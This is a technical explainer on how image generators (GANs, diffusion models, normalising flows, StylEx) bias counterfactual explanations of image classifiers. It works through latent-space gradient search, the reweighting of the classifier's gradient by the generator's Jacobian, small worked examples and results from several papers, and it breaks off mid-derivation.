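# Generator bias in GAN- and diffusion-based counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

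## Counterfactual explanations and why they use image generators

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to machine learning with the example of a loan application. An applicant with an income of £30,000 does not get the loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. This information is useful to the applicant, and finding it does not require examining the model's internals.

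A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an altered copy of an image that the classifier labels differently from the original. For example, a face labelled "smiling" might be paired with nearly the same face with its mouth closed, labelled "not smiling". Developers use such pairs to look for faults. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used them to find that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had learned to associate watermarks with the class "granny smith" because of a bias in the training photographs.

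Most current methods use a second learned model, the generator, to produce the altered image. That image therefore depends on both the generator and the classifier, but the explanation concerns only the classifier.

### The counterfactual search

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed set. The image is stored as a list of numbers, roughly 200,000 of them for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. When there are only two classes, a single score $f(x)$ is enough. It is positive if the classifier puts image $x$ in the first class and negative if it puts $x$ in the second. The gradient of the score, $\nabla_x f(x)$, is a list as long as the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value increases and the others stay fixed. This list is quick to compute for a neural network, so a program can raise or lower the score by repeatedly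 changing the image slightly along the gradient or against it.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for a counterfactual as

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x})<0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, with a positive score, $\tilde{x}$ is the candidate, and $d$ measures the distance between them. $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold, the set of images that look like real examples of the domain. The distance has to be small because any picture from the other class would flip the decision, but comparing $x$ with an arbitrary one would not show which of their many differences mattered.

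The manifold condition is a later addition. Wachter and colleagues minimised only two things, the gap between the new score and a target score $y'$ and the distance from the original:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x'),$$

where the procedure raises the weight $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. They tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The data coded race as 0 or 1. The search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4, which no student can have. In a table the repair is easy: they fixed race at 0 and then at 1, ran the search both times and kept the closer result. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for which lists of 200,000 numbers are photographs of a face.

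### What a search over pixels returns

A search that can move every pixel freely tends to return an adversarial example, a change too small for a person to notice that nevertheless changes the classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect and also found that the same change could mislead a second network with different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a one-step recipe:

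$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever increases the error. This was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with no visible change to the picture. The proposed explanation was that networks behave too much like linear functions. If a score were simply a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $w_i$, such a step could change it by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, which can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny because the sum has 200,000 terms.

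Wachter and colleagues called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered image is close to the original and flips the decision, but it seems to lie slightly outside $\mathcal{M}$, the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could characterise that space better.

Boreiko and colleagues ran a pixel search on an ordinary ResNet50 image classifier, which became highly confident in the target class even though the search had added no features of that class. When they ran the same search on networks that had gone through adversarial training, meaning they had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them, recognisable features of the target class appeared. Using a robust classifier is therefore one solution. But an auditor who has to explain a non-robust network already in use can't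 substitute a robust one, because the explanation would then be of a different network. The alternative is to leave the classifier as it is and limit the search to images that a generator can produce.

### GANs, diffusion models and latent spaces

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Each round of training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and the generated images gradually come to resemble the training images. The space of all latent codes, called the latent space, has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. StyleGAN, a family of GANs popular for faces, uses codes of 512 numbers by default. Neighbouring codes usually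 give similar images, so a small step in latent space might turn a head slightly or lighten the hair.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. An ordinary diffusion model has no compact code, because its intermediate states are noisy images with as many numbers as the finished picture. Latent diffusion models instead compress each image first and add the noise to the compressed version. Counterfactual methods can steer the denoising steps with the classifier's gradient, which is called guidance.

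Editing a real photograph requires finding a code from which the generator can redraw it, a step called inversion for GANs. Some methods train an encoder, a network that maps images to codes. Others start from an arbitrary code and adjust it until the generator's output matches the photograph, pixel by pixel and in the internal responses of another pretrained network. With a diffusion model, a common approach is to add a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and then denoise it, which keeps the broad layout but redraws the detail.

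Once the photograph has a code $z$, the search can run on the code. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do this in the simplest possible way. With $G$ for the generator and $\eta$ for a step size, they repeat

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the score of the generated image $G(z)$ reaches a target (a minus sign lowers the score instead). As their title suggests, this is an adversarial attack, carried out on the code and not on the pixels. The results look quite different. On handwritten digits, with a small generator that used 64-number codes, a 4 became a 9 as its left prong curled and lengthened, which is a change anyone can read.

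A generator probably removes the great majority of meaningless flips, but it lets some through. Inversion is only approximate. When Goldwasser and Hooker encoded photographs from CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity pictures, some reconstructions had altered the person's profile, eyes or hair before the search began. Ordinary movement through latent space can also leave the manifold, which *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) tries to prevent by using a different geometry for the latent space. And some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave it, but a search within a learned manifold finds others that are much closer to it.

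### Three questions one picture may seem to answer

A counterfactual explanation might pair a brain scan that a classifier labels healthy with an edited copy that it labels as showing a tumour. A viewer could take the pair as showing what the classifier responds to, how scans with and without tumours differ in this dataset, or what this patient's scan would look like if the patient had a tumour. Only the first of these explains the classifier, and a pair that shows one of the others well can be a bad explanation of the classifier.

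*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing a medical image classifier from simulating a disease. If a small, medically meaningless change is enough to make the classifier label an image as diseased, an audit should reveal that change, even if it looks nothing like a tumour.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses counterfactuals to study differences in the data rather than a classifier's decisions. The method takes two sets of images, such as healthy and tumour scans, learns which factors the sets share and which are specific to each, and swaps the specific ones. He and Gori call the results visual counterfactual explanations, although no classifier is used to generate them. They consider it an advantage that the images are less sensitive to a classifier's biases and shortcuts, but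 an auditor is looking for those shortcuts. In their evaluation, a separate classifier trained on real scans gave the intended new label to 91.4% of the edited brain images, although it had no influence on how they were made. Most competent classifiers will change their decision when shown a good image of the other class, so a high flip rate (the share of inputs for which a method produces a decision-changing image) is weak evidence that the method shows anything about one classifier in particular.

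In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish the boundary that a classifier has learned from the true boundary between the classes. A search that stops just past the learned boundary may produce a digit that the classifier labels as a 6 but that lacks the key features of a real 6. They consider such an image uninformative and potentially misleading, and their method can continue towards a convincing 6. This is sensible if the aim is to produce new training images, as it partly is for them, but the unconvincing digit is more informative if the aim is to learn what makes the classifier output "6".

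Answering a counterfactual question about the world requires causal knowledge that neither the classifier nor the image generator has. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) illustrates this with a wet floor. To find out whether the floor would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, one sets the sprinkler to off, keeps the weather the same, and works out what follows. A counterfactual search instead starts by requiring a different output and then looks at what has changed. Parafita and Vitrià point out that some of those changes may appear only because they make the real cause more likely, and a viewer can mistake them for the cause. Wachter and colleagues claim only that their counterfactual explanations describe what the model relies on, which may have nothing to do with reality, just as a person may trust someone only for being a Capricorn.

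### Plausibility, faithfulness and generator bias

Two standards for judging counterfactual images are plausibility, which is how realistic they look to people, and faithfulness (sometimes called fidelity), which is how well the explanation matches what the classifier responds to. Bender and colleagues argue that a crude picture that correctly reveals the feature the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that does not. Plausibility still matters, because an adversarial example is faithful in the narrow sense that the classifier does respond to the changed pixels, but a person learns nothing from it.

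One of Goldwasser and Hooker's edits shows how the two standards can differ. To change the output of a gender classifier on a CelebA photograph, their search produced a realistic face with noticeably shorter hair and most other features intact. A viewer comparing the two images would conclude that the classifier relies on hair length, and it may well do so. But the same edit could appear if the classifier relied on lipstick and the generator had learned from celebrity photographs that faces without lipstick mostly have short hair. Removing the lipstick would then flip the decision and also shorten the hair, and the viewer would notice the hair.

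Bender and colleagues built a dataset in which the correct explanation is known. Each image shows a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in the training images the background's brightness is correlated with it, and the classifier learned to rely on the background, which covers many more pixels. DiME, a diffusion-based method, flipped the classifier's decision on 31.9% of the images but almost never changed the background in them. It scored 0.0 on a measure where 100 means that counterfactuals alter the dominant feature as often as the classifier relies on it. A viewer could not have learned from these pictures that the classifier relied on the background. Only 28.4% of the flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the first, so most depended on quirks of the first network's weights. Bender and colleagues were promoting a rival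 method, which flipped every image and scored 103.9. Someone more invested in DiME might have got better results from it, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

The generator does not explain this failure, however, because the rival method used the same type of diffusion model and did change the backgrounds. Bender and colleagues attribute the failure to searches that get stuck where the classifier's score is flat or bumpy. Kelly and colleagues name three things that a generated counterfactual may reflect: the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, and accidents of the optimisation. Generator bias is the part of a counterfactual explanation that comes from the generator's training data, design or sampling rather than from the classifier. The altered eyes and profiles in the CelebA reconstructions are clear instances, because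 they appeared before the classifier was involved. The haircut would be another if the lipstick, not the haircut, flipped the decision. Bias can also be an omission. If the classifier responds to something that the generator never draws, the search cannot show it, and the viewer sees some other change or gets no counterfactual.

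## How a generator changes what the search can find

Goldwasser and Hooker's search changes a code $z$ in small steps until the classifier's score for the image $G(z)$ reaches a target. The classifier's gradient guides each step in latent space, and the generator turns that step into a change in the image. A single matrix, which depends only on the generator and the current code, describes how this change differs from the one the classifier's gradient alone would produce.

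### One step of the search

Suppose the generator turns 512 code numbers into 200,000 pixel values. Its Jacobian $J$ is a table with a row for each pixel value and a column for each code number. Each entry gives the rate at which that pixel value changes as that code number increases. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J^{\top}\nabla f,$$

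where $\nabla f$ is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels at the image $x=G(z)$. The result has 512 entries, one for each code number. Each entry adds up, over all the pixels that the code number affects, how much those pixel changes would raise the score. The search moves the code by $\eta J^{\top}\nabla f$, and for a small step size $\eta$ the image moves by

$$\Delta x \approx J\,(\eta J^{\top}\nabla f) = \eta\, J J^{\top}\nabla f.$$

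A gradient step in pixel space moves the image by $\eta\nabla f$. A step in latent space multiplies this change by $JJ^{\top}$, to first order, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) derives this expression and uses it to defend searching in latent space.

The generator's possible changes to an image break down into perpendicular patterns of pixel change $u_1, u_2, \dots$ with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, where a code step of length one can move the image by $\sigma_i$ along $u_i$. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by $JJ^{\top}$ scales its component along each $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so a pattern ten times as strong as another gets a hundred times the weight. A generator with 512 code numbers has at most 512 patterns of non-zero strength, so the search discards whatever part of the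 gradient lies in the other 199,000 or so directions.

The score still rises by about $\eta\,\lVert J^{\top}\nabla f\rVert^2$, which is never negative. A latent search can therefore flip the classifier's decision even when the image moves in quite a different direction from the classifier's gradient. Checking for a flip will not reveal the reweighting.

The formula is exact only for very small, plain gradient steps. Dombrowski and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each number in the code, which in effect puts another matrix between $J$ and $J^{\top}$. The Jacobian also changes as the code moves, so a full search adds up many steps, each with a slightly different matrix. In every case, the image can change only in ways the generator can produce.

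### A two-feature example

A classifier $f$ labels portraits "smiling" or "not smiling". Let $m$ be the curve of the mouth and $s$ the darkness of a photographer's stamp in the corner. The gradient $\nabla f$ then has just two entries, one for $m$ and one for $s$.

Suppose the classifier uses only the mouth, so its gradient is $(1,0)$. The generator, however, learned from photographs in which smiling people often had the stamp in the corner, and its matrix links the two features:

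$$JJ^{\top}\nabla f=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stamp darkens by 0.8 for each unit of smile, although the classifier does not use the stamp. An auditor who saw the stamp appear when the label flipped could easily report a fault the classifier does not have. A classifier that used only the stamp would get $(0.8, 1)$. Both pictures would show a smile and a stamp, so the viewer would have to use their proportions to work out which classifier produced each picture.

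This generator is able to draw a smile without a stamp. One Jacobian that gives the matrix above is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

in which the first code number changes the mouth by 1 and the stamp by 0.8, and the second changes only the stamp. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 4/3 produces the smile alone. But that takes a code step of length 1.67, while the linked edit raises the score just as much with a step of length 1, and gradient search takes the steepest route through latent space. Cao and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. The code of an ordinary generator mixes features that define the class, such as which digit an image shows, with residual ones such as handwriting style, so a step in the code changes both.

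Some methods add a penalty on the distance between the original image and the counterfactual, which would favour changing only the smile because that alters the image less. When Dombrowski and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, the counterfactuals stayed closer to the originals, but the search took longer and the counterfactuals changed the prediction of a second, independently trained classifier less often. One possible reason is that the penalty restores some of the weak patterns that the generator had filtered out, and some of those are adversarial.

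Now suppose the classifier relies mainly on the stamp, with gradient $(0.2, 1)$, and the generator cannot draw stamps at all:

$$JJ^{\top}\nabla f=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the mouth changes. Each unit of mouth raises the score by 0.2, so the mouth has to move 5 units to raise the score by 1, where one unit of stamp would have been enough. The resulting image shows a very wide grin, and the auditor concludes that the classifier bases its score on the mouth. If the classifier used only the stamp, $J^{\top}\nabla f$ would be zero and the search would never leave the starting image.

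An unusually large edit, or a failure to find one, can come from the classifier as well as from a gap in the generator. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) used no image generator. They searched the internal representations of pretrained networks for changes that would flip the prediction of a simple linear classifier on top, giving every search the same step budget and maximum distance. Between two networks whose accuracy differed by only 0.01, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points on handwritten digits and, in a similar comparison, by 27 points on chest X-rays. Equally good classifiers vary a great deal in how far their decision boundaries lie from the data, so the size of an edit alone does not identify a gap in the generator.

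The most extreme generator has only one direction of change, say $j=(1, 0.8)$. Then $JJ^{\top}=jj^{\top}$ is a matrix of rank one, and

$$JJ^{\top}\nabla f=(j\cdot\nabla f)\,j.$$

The classifier determines only the number that multiplies $j$, so explanations of different classifiers differ only in sign and size. The mouth-only classifier gives $j$, the stamp-only classifier gives $0.8j$, and a classifier with gradient $(1,-2)$ gives $-0.6j$, which reverses the edit. The search continues until the score reaches its target, so even the size of the edit depends mostly on the starting score and the stopping rule.

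Trained image generators have many directions, which differ in strength. Dombrowski and colleagues measured these strengths in generators they had trained on four image datasets, averaging over 100 random images from each, and found a few large values and many small ones. If a classifier relies on a weakly drawn pattern but responds even slightly to strongly drawn ones, its explanation will therefore tend to consist of the strongly drawn ones.

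### The case for the filter

Dombrowski and colleagues think latent search works because of the reweighting. A classifier trains only on images on or near the data manifold, so its training does not constrain its gradient in directions that lead away from the manifold. Adversarial examples exploit those directions. A generator that removes only those directions filters out noise that would be uninformative to a viewer.

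Their proof concerns normalising flows. A flow is an invertible generator with as many code numbers as pixel values, so every image has exactly one code. A smooth map with a smooth inverse is called a diffeomorphism, and they call the images their method produces diffeomorphic counterfactuals. The search is the same as Goldwasser and Hooker's.

They assume that real images fill a layer of small thickness $\delta$ around a manifold $\mathcal{D}$ that has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. They also assume that the flow fits the data well, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between probability distributions, is below some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Then the entries of $JJ^{\top}$ for directions perpendicular to the manifold shrink to zero as $\delta$ does.

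When the flow fits well enough for the divergence to be small, more than a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its images fall inside the layer. The codes follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread in every direction, so to fit them into a very thin layer, the flow has to shrink every code step that would cross it. This makes $\sigma_i$ small for the perpendicular patterns. The search multiplies the gradient by $\sigma_i^2$, which removes almost all of the adversarial part.

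They tested this on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, for which they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. The classifier separated the helix's upper half from its lower half. They compared 1,000 successful searches in the ordinary coordinates with 1,000 in the flow's latent space. The median distance from the end point to the helix was 2.34 for the ordinary searches and 0.01 for the latent ones.

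The search flipped a classifier that detected blond hair in CelebA portraits by changing mostly the hair, leaving the face and background nearly constant. The new images usually also flipped a much simpler classifier trained separately on the same data, and did so far more often than adversarial examples. This transfer supports the claim that the images are realistic but, like a high flip rate, it is weak evidence about the original classifier in particular.

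The theorem covers only the directions perpendicular to the manifold. It does not determine how the generator weights the realistic changes that remain. A generator that links the smile and the stamp still satisfies it, because portraits with both features are realistic. On the helix only one direction remains, so $JJ^{\top}$ has almost exactly rank one and every classifier gets the same edit, either up or down the helix. This is harmless on the helix because position is the only feature of the data, but portraits have many features.

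Two flows can both reproduce the distribution of real images exactly and still give different counterfactuals for the same classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest image that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence, and they measure closeness by the generator's own geometry, which depends on its Jacobian. Suppose one flow fits the distribution exactly, and a second flow first rotates each code about the origin, by an angle that grows with the code's distance from the origin, and then applies the first flow. The rotation leaves the normal distribution of codes unchanged, so both flows draw the same images equally often. Their Jacobians differ, however, so the counterfactuals would in general differ too.

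One of their own illustrations has a related problem. They imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as the squares, and a classifier that has learned to use size. They say counterfactuals would reveal this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. But a generator trained on that dataset gets no examples of large squares, which are off the data manifold. If the generator has learned the manifold well, the search will probably turn a small square into a large circle, whether the classifier uses size or shape.

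### Where trained generators depart from the theory

The theorem describes the limit in which the layer of real images becomes infinitely thin. It does not bound how much of the adversarial part remains for a particular flow and set of photographs. A flow can also fit the data badly. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* gives an example in which the data surrounds a hole that a trained flow represents poorly, so a search can pass through a region that contains no real data.

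The flow becomes impractical for large images because every layer has to be as wide as the image, which takes a lot of memory. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore extend the theory to GANs and autoencoders (networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it), whose codes are much smaller than the image. This extension requires a stronger assumption, $\mathcal{D}\subset G(\mathcal{Z})$, which means that the generator can produce every image on the data manifold. The generator that cannot produce stamps violates this assumption if stamps occur in real photographs.

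An autoencoder is exactly invertible only if it was trained perfectly and its code has as many dimensions as the data manifold. A GAN may have no code for a given photograph, or several, and the methods that search for one are not guaranteed to find it.

Dombrowski and colleagues also informally compared two generators on one classifier. With a flow, the backgrounds of the CelebA portraits hardly changed when the classifier's prediction went from "not blond" to "blond". With a GAN, the reconstructions already differed from the photographs before the search began, most visibly when the background was busy or the pose unusual (in one portrait the GAN did not reproduce an arm properly), and the search then changed the backgrounds further. They attribute this to imperfect inversion and the quality of the GAN. The comparison consists of a few selected pictures with no measurements, but the classifier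 was the same in both cases, so the extra background changes must come from the generator or the inversion.

Some methods instead train the generator to take the classifier's label as an input, then redraw the image with a different label while keeping the rest of the code fixed. Cao and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Most such methods need a new generator for each classifier, and the separate classes no longer form one continuous latent space. Their method, LeapFactual, uses a single flow between codes to remove the information that goes with the old label and add the information that goes with the new one. This avoids $JJ^{\top}$, but it does not separate the smile from the stamp. If stamps accompany smiles in the training images, the label "smiling" carries information about stamps, and a generator that learns to draw what goes with the label will learn to draw stamps too.

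*ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses no separate generator. Its classifier is an invertible network, so the method can shift an image's internal code towards another class and run the network backwards to generate the counterfactual. The shift is the difference between the average codes of the two classes, scaled to reach or pass the decision boundary. Hvilshøj and colleagues expect features unrelated to the class, such as the background, to cancel out in the averages, but a stamp that mostly appears with smiles would not. The method works only for invertible classifiers, and they note that these networks trade accuracy against the quality of the images they can generate.

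### Misleading variation along the manifold

Bender and colleagues argue that a counterfactual could mislead even if the generator worked as the theory requires and every image along the search was realistic. A classifier's score goes up and down over short distances, between realistic images as well as away from them. A search for the nearest flip may therefore stop in a small local dip that does not represent how the score varies more broadly. The viewer would then see a realistic change, such as a slightly different shadow, that flips the classification of this image but not most others.

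They rely here on the on-manifold adversarial examples of *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. According to that study, resistance to these examples is closely related to how well a classifier performs on new images, and training on them improved that performance. This suggests that many of these dips are ordinary mistakes on realistic images. By Kelly and colleagues' standard for an audit, such a dip would count as a finding. Bender and colleagues want to know which features the classifier relies on in general, and the dips make those features harder to identify.

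The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) is based on the idea of averaging the classifier's gradient over nearby points, which would cancel the short ups and downs. Averaging directly would take too much computation, so SCE instead trains a second network $\hat f$, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier $f$. The surrogate's activation functions, which set how each unit responds to its inputs, give it smoother gradients. Its training images also include adversarial examples and blends of pairs of images.

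The search starts from the original image and repeats a few operations. It adds noise, lets a diffusion model remove it, and computes the gradient of the surrogate's score back through all the denoising steps. The image then moves by

$$\Delta x = -\gamma\, J_D^{\top}\,\nabla \hat f,$$

where $J_D$ is the Jacobian of the whole denoising process and $\gamma$ the step size. The generator's Jacobian appears once here, because the search moves the image itself and not a code, but it still filters the gradient. Next the program blocks directions that an earlier counterfactual for the same image has used, which forces the method to look for a second explanation. It also resets parts of the picture to the original pixels to keep the edit small. The loop ends when the original classifier $f$, not the surrogate, gives a score below a threshold. When Bender and colleagues switched off the smoothing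 on their dataset of squares, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%.

Since the stopping test uses $f$, every flip is a real flip of the classifier under audit. But the surrogate determines the direction of the edit, so the search relies on a second approximation in addition to the generator's. The two networks can give the same output on every training image and still have different gradients. Suppose the classifier uses only the mouth, $f=m$, and that in all the training images the stamp is as dark as the smile is wide, so $s=m$. A surrogate $\hat f = 0.5m+0.5s$ then matches $f$ on every image, and also on every blend of two images. Its gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so even with a generator that treated both features equally, the search would add as much stamp as smile before $f$ flipped.

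Adversarial training images may break such ties, since they need not follow the correlation. But they also make the surrogate more robust than the original classifier, which brings back part of the problem of explaining a robust classifier instead of the one in use. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a subtle combination of mechanisms and auxiliary models, and suggest trying simpler local approximations of the classifier.

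## StylEx: explaining a classifier through a GAN's style coordinates

A gradient search through latent space changes every number in the latent code at once, so the edited image may differ from the original in several ways, and the viewer has to guess which ones mattered. The early GAN methods share this drawback, including GANalyze (Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2019) and *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla and colleagues, 2019), which both draw a smooth transition from one class towards the other. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a classifier that tells lions from cheetahs, where GANalyze changes every relevant feature of the animal together. They considered a method by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2020) the closest to what they wanted, but it worked only on small images, and each of its published explanations showed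 only one change.

One way to get separate features is to have people label them in advance. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, train a GAN or an autoencoder whose code has two parts, a list $\mathbf{z}$ for general appearance and a list $\mathbf{a}$ of human-labelled attributes. They then adjust both until the classifier's decision flips, with a penalty on how far each moves from its starting value. Changes in $\mathbf{a}$ correspond to named attributes, but the search can also change $\mathbf{z}$, whose numbers have no names, and $\mathbf{a}$ has no entries for unlabelled features.

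Lang and colleagues' method, StylEx, looks for separate features without needing labels for them. It trains a GAN for the classifier it explains, then tests the GAN's style coordinates one by one to find those that change the classifier's score.

### Training a generator for one classifier

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which converts its code into a set of style coordinates controlling the layers that draw the image. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the code numbers plus a constant. The space of these coordinates is called StyleSpace. In 2020, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman observed that a single coordinate often controls a single recognisable feature. They used known labels to find these coordinates in a generator trained without reference to any classifier. Such a generator may have no coordinate for a feature that matters to a given classifier.

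Lang and colleagues therefore bring the classifier into the training, in two places. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code $w=E(x)$. The program then appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to the code, so that the style coordinates become

$$s = A_w\,w + A_c\,C(x) + b,$$

where the matrices $A_w$ and $A_c$ and the constants $b$ are learned. The generator draws a reconstruction $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$ from these coordinates. Making a generator depend on an extra input in this way is called conditioning. The classifier enters a second time through the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

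$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual GAN contest with a discriminator. The regularisation term $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages code steps of equal length to change the image by equal amounts. The reconstruction term keeps $x'$ close to $x$ in three respects:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x'-x\rVert_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x) + \lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_1.$$

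StylEx's three reconstruction losses compare the pixels of the original and reconstructed images, a pretrained network's internal responses to them (LPIPS), and their encoder codes. The published formula adds the losses without weights, but a later reimplementation lists weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The classifier term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs on the reconstruction and on the original:

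$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\big] = \sum_c C_c(x')\,\log\frac{C_c(x')}{C_c(x)}.$$

Suppose a classifier of plant leaves assigns a 90% probability of "sick" to an image of a leaf because of a few small brown spots, and the generator redraws the leaf without them. The pixel error is small because the spots cover little of the image. But if the probability of "sick" drops to 10%, the classifier term is $0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 1.76$, and it falls to zero only when the two outputs agree. Training therefore pushes the generator to restore whatever raised the classifier's probability of "sick".

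The Google blog post *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) overstates what this term does when it says the term "guarantees" that the generated image will include the subtle details that matter to the classifier. The term constrains the classifier's output on the image, and the generator learns to satisfy it by following the classifier's gradient, which is also used to produce adversarial examples. A faint pattern that raised the "sick" score would lower this term as effectively as painted spots would, and might raise the other terms only a little. The published edits show visible spots and rot, so the generators clearly learned real features, but a hidden pattern could accompany them, and agreement between $C(x')$ and $C(x)$ cannot rule this out.

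### AttFind: testing one coordinate at a time

Once the generator is trained, a procedure called AttFind searches its style coordinates. To explain what makes a classifier output $y$, such as "old", AttFind takes a set of images that the classifier labels differently and repeats the following steps.

1. For each image and each style coordinate, move the coordinate by a fixed amount up and then down, redraw the image each time, and record the change in the classifier's score for $y$. The score here is the logit, the raw output before the classifier converts its outputs to probabilities.
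2. Average these changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction. If moving a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, set its effect to zero.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. Remove every image on which that change alone raised the score by more than a threshold $t$, since the coordinate now "explains" those images.

The loop ends when no images are left or AttFind has found a chosen number of coordinates. Because of the check in step 2, AttFind might find no colour coordinate for a classifier that calls a leaf sick when it is either too pale or too dark.

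A small invented case shows how the removal step affects the result. Four portraits are labelled "young", three coordinates are available, the threshold is 1, and the entries are the changes in the score for "old":

| Image | Coordinate A | Coordinate B | Coordinate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

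AttFind selects A and removes images 1 and 2. Over the remaining two images, B averages 0.2 and C averages 1.3, so AttFind selects C, removes both images and stops. It never lists B, although B had the second-largest average effect at the start. The resulting list is short and varied, which helps the reader, but a coordinate's absence from it is not evidence that the classifier does not use the feature that the coordinate controls.

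For a perceived-age classifier trained on portraits, the first four coordinates AttFind selected changed features that Lang and colleagues labelled skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. For retinal photographs, the leading coordinates added or removed known signs of disease.

Lang and colleagues describe two ways to explain the decision on a single image. Independent selection changes each attribute separately and returns those with the largest effects on that image. On one portrait, it found five attributes that each changed the age score considerably, and they were not the ones with the largest average effect across many portraits. Subset selection is for cases in which no single change flips the decision. Testing every combination of $k$ attributes would take on the order of $2^k$ tests, so the program starts with the most influential attribute, repeatedly adds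 the one that helps most given those already chosen, and stops when the decision flips. On one leaf, three changes that each had a small effect flipped the decision when combined.

They also measured how often changing up to ten attributes flips the decision, using 1,000 random images per classifier. The flip rate was 93.9% for perceived age but only 25.0% for cats versus dogs, where reaching 94% took 40 attributes. They attribute the lower rate to the large visual differences between the two animals. An explanation with 40 simultaneous changes has much the same defect as GANalyze's, since the viewer can hardly tell which changes were needed to flip the decision.

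### The coordinate and the feature that a viewer names

AttFind's relation to gradient search is fairly direct. If $j_1, j_2, \dots$ are the columns of the generator's Jacobian, this time with respect to the style coordinates, then

$$JJ^{\top}\nabla f = \sum_i (j_i\cdot\nabla f)\,j_i.$$

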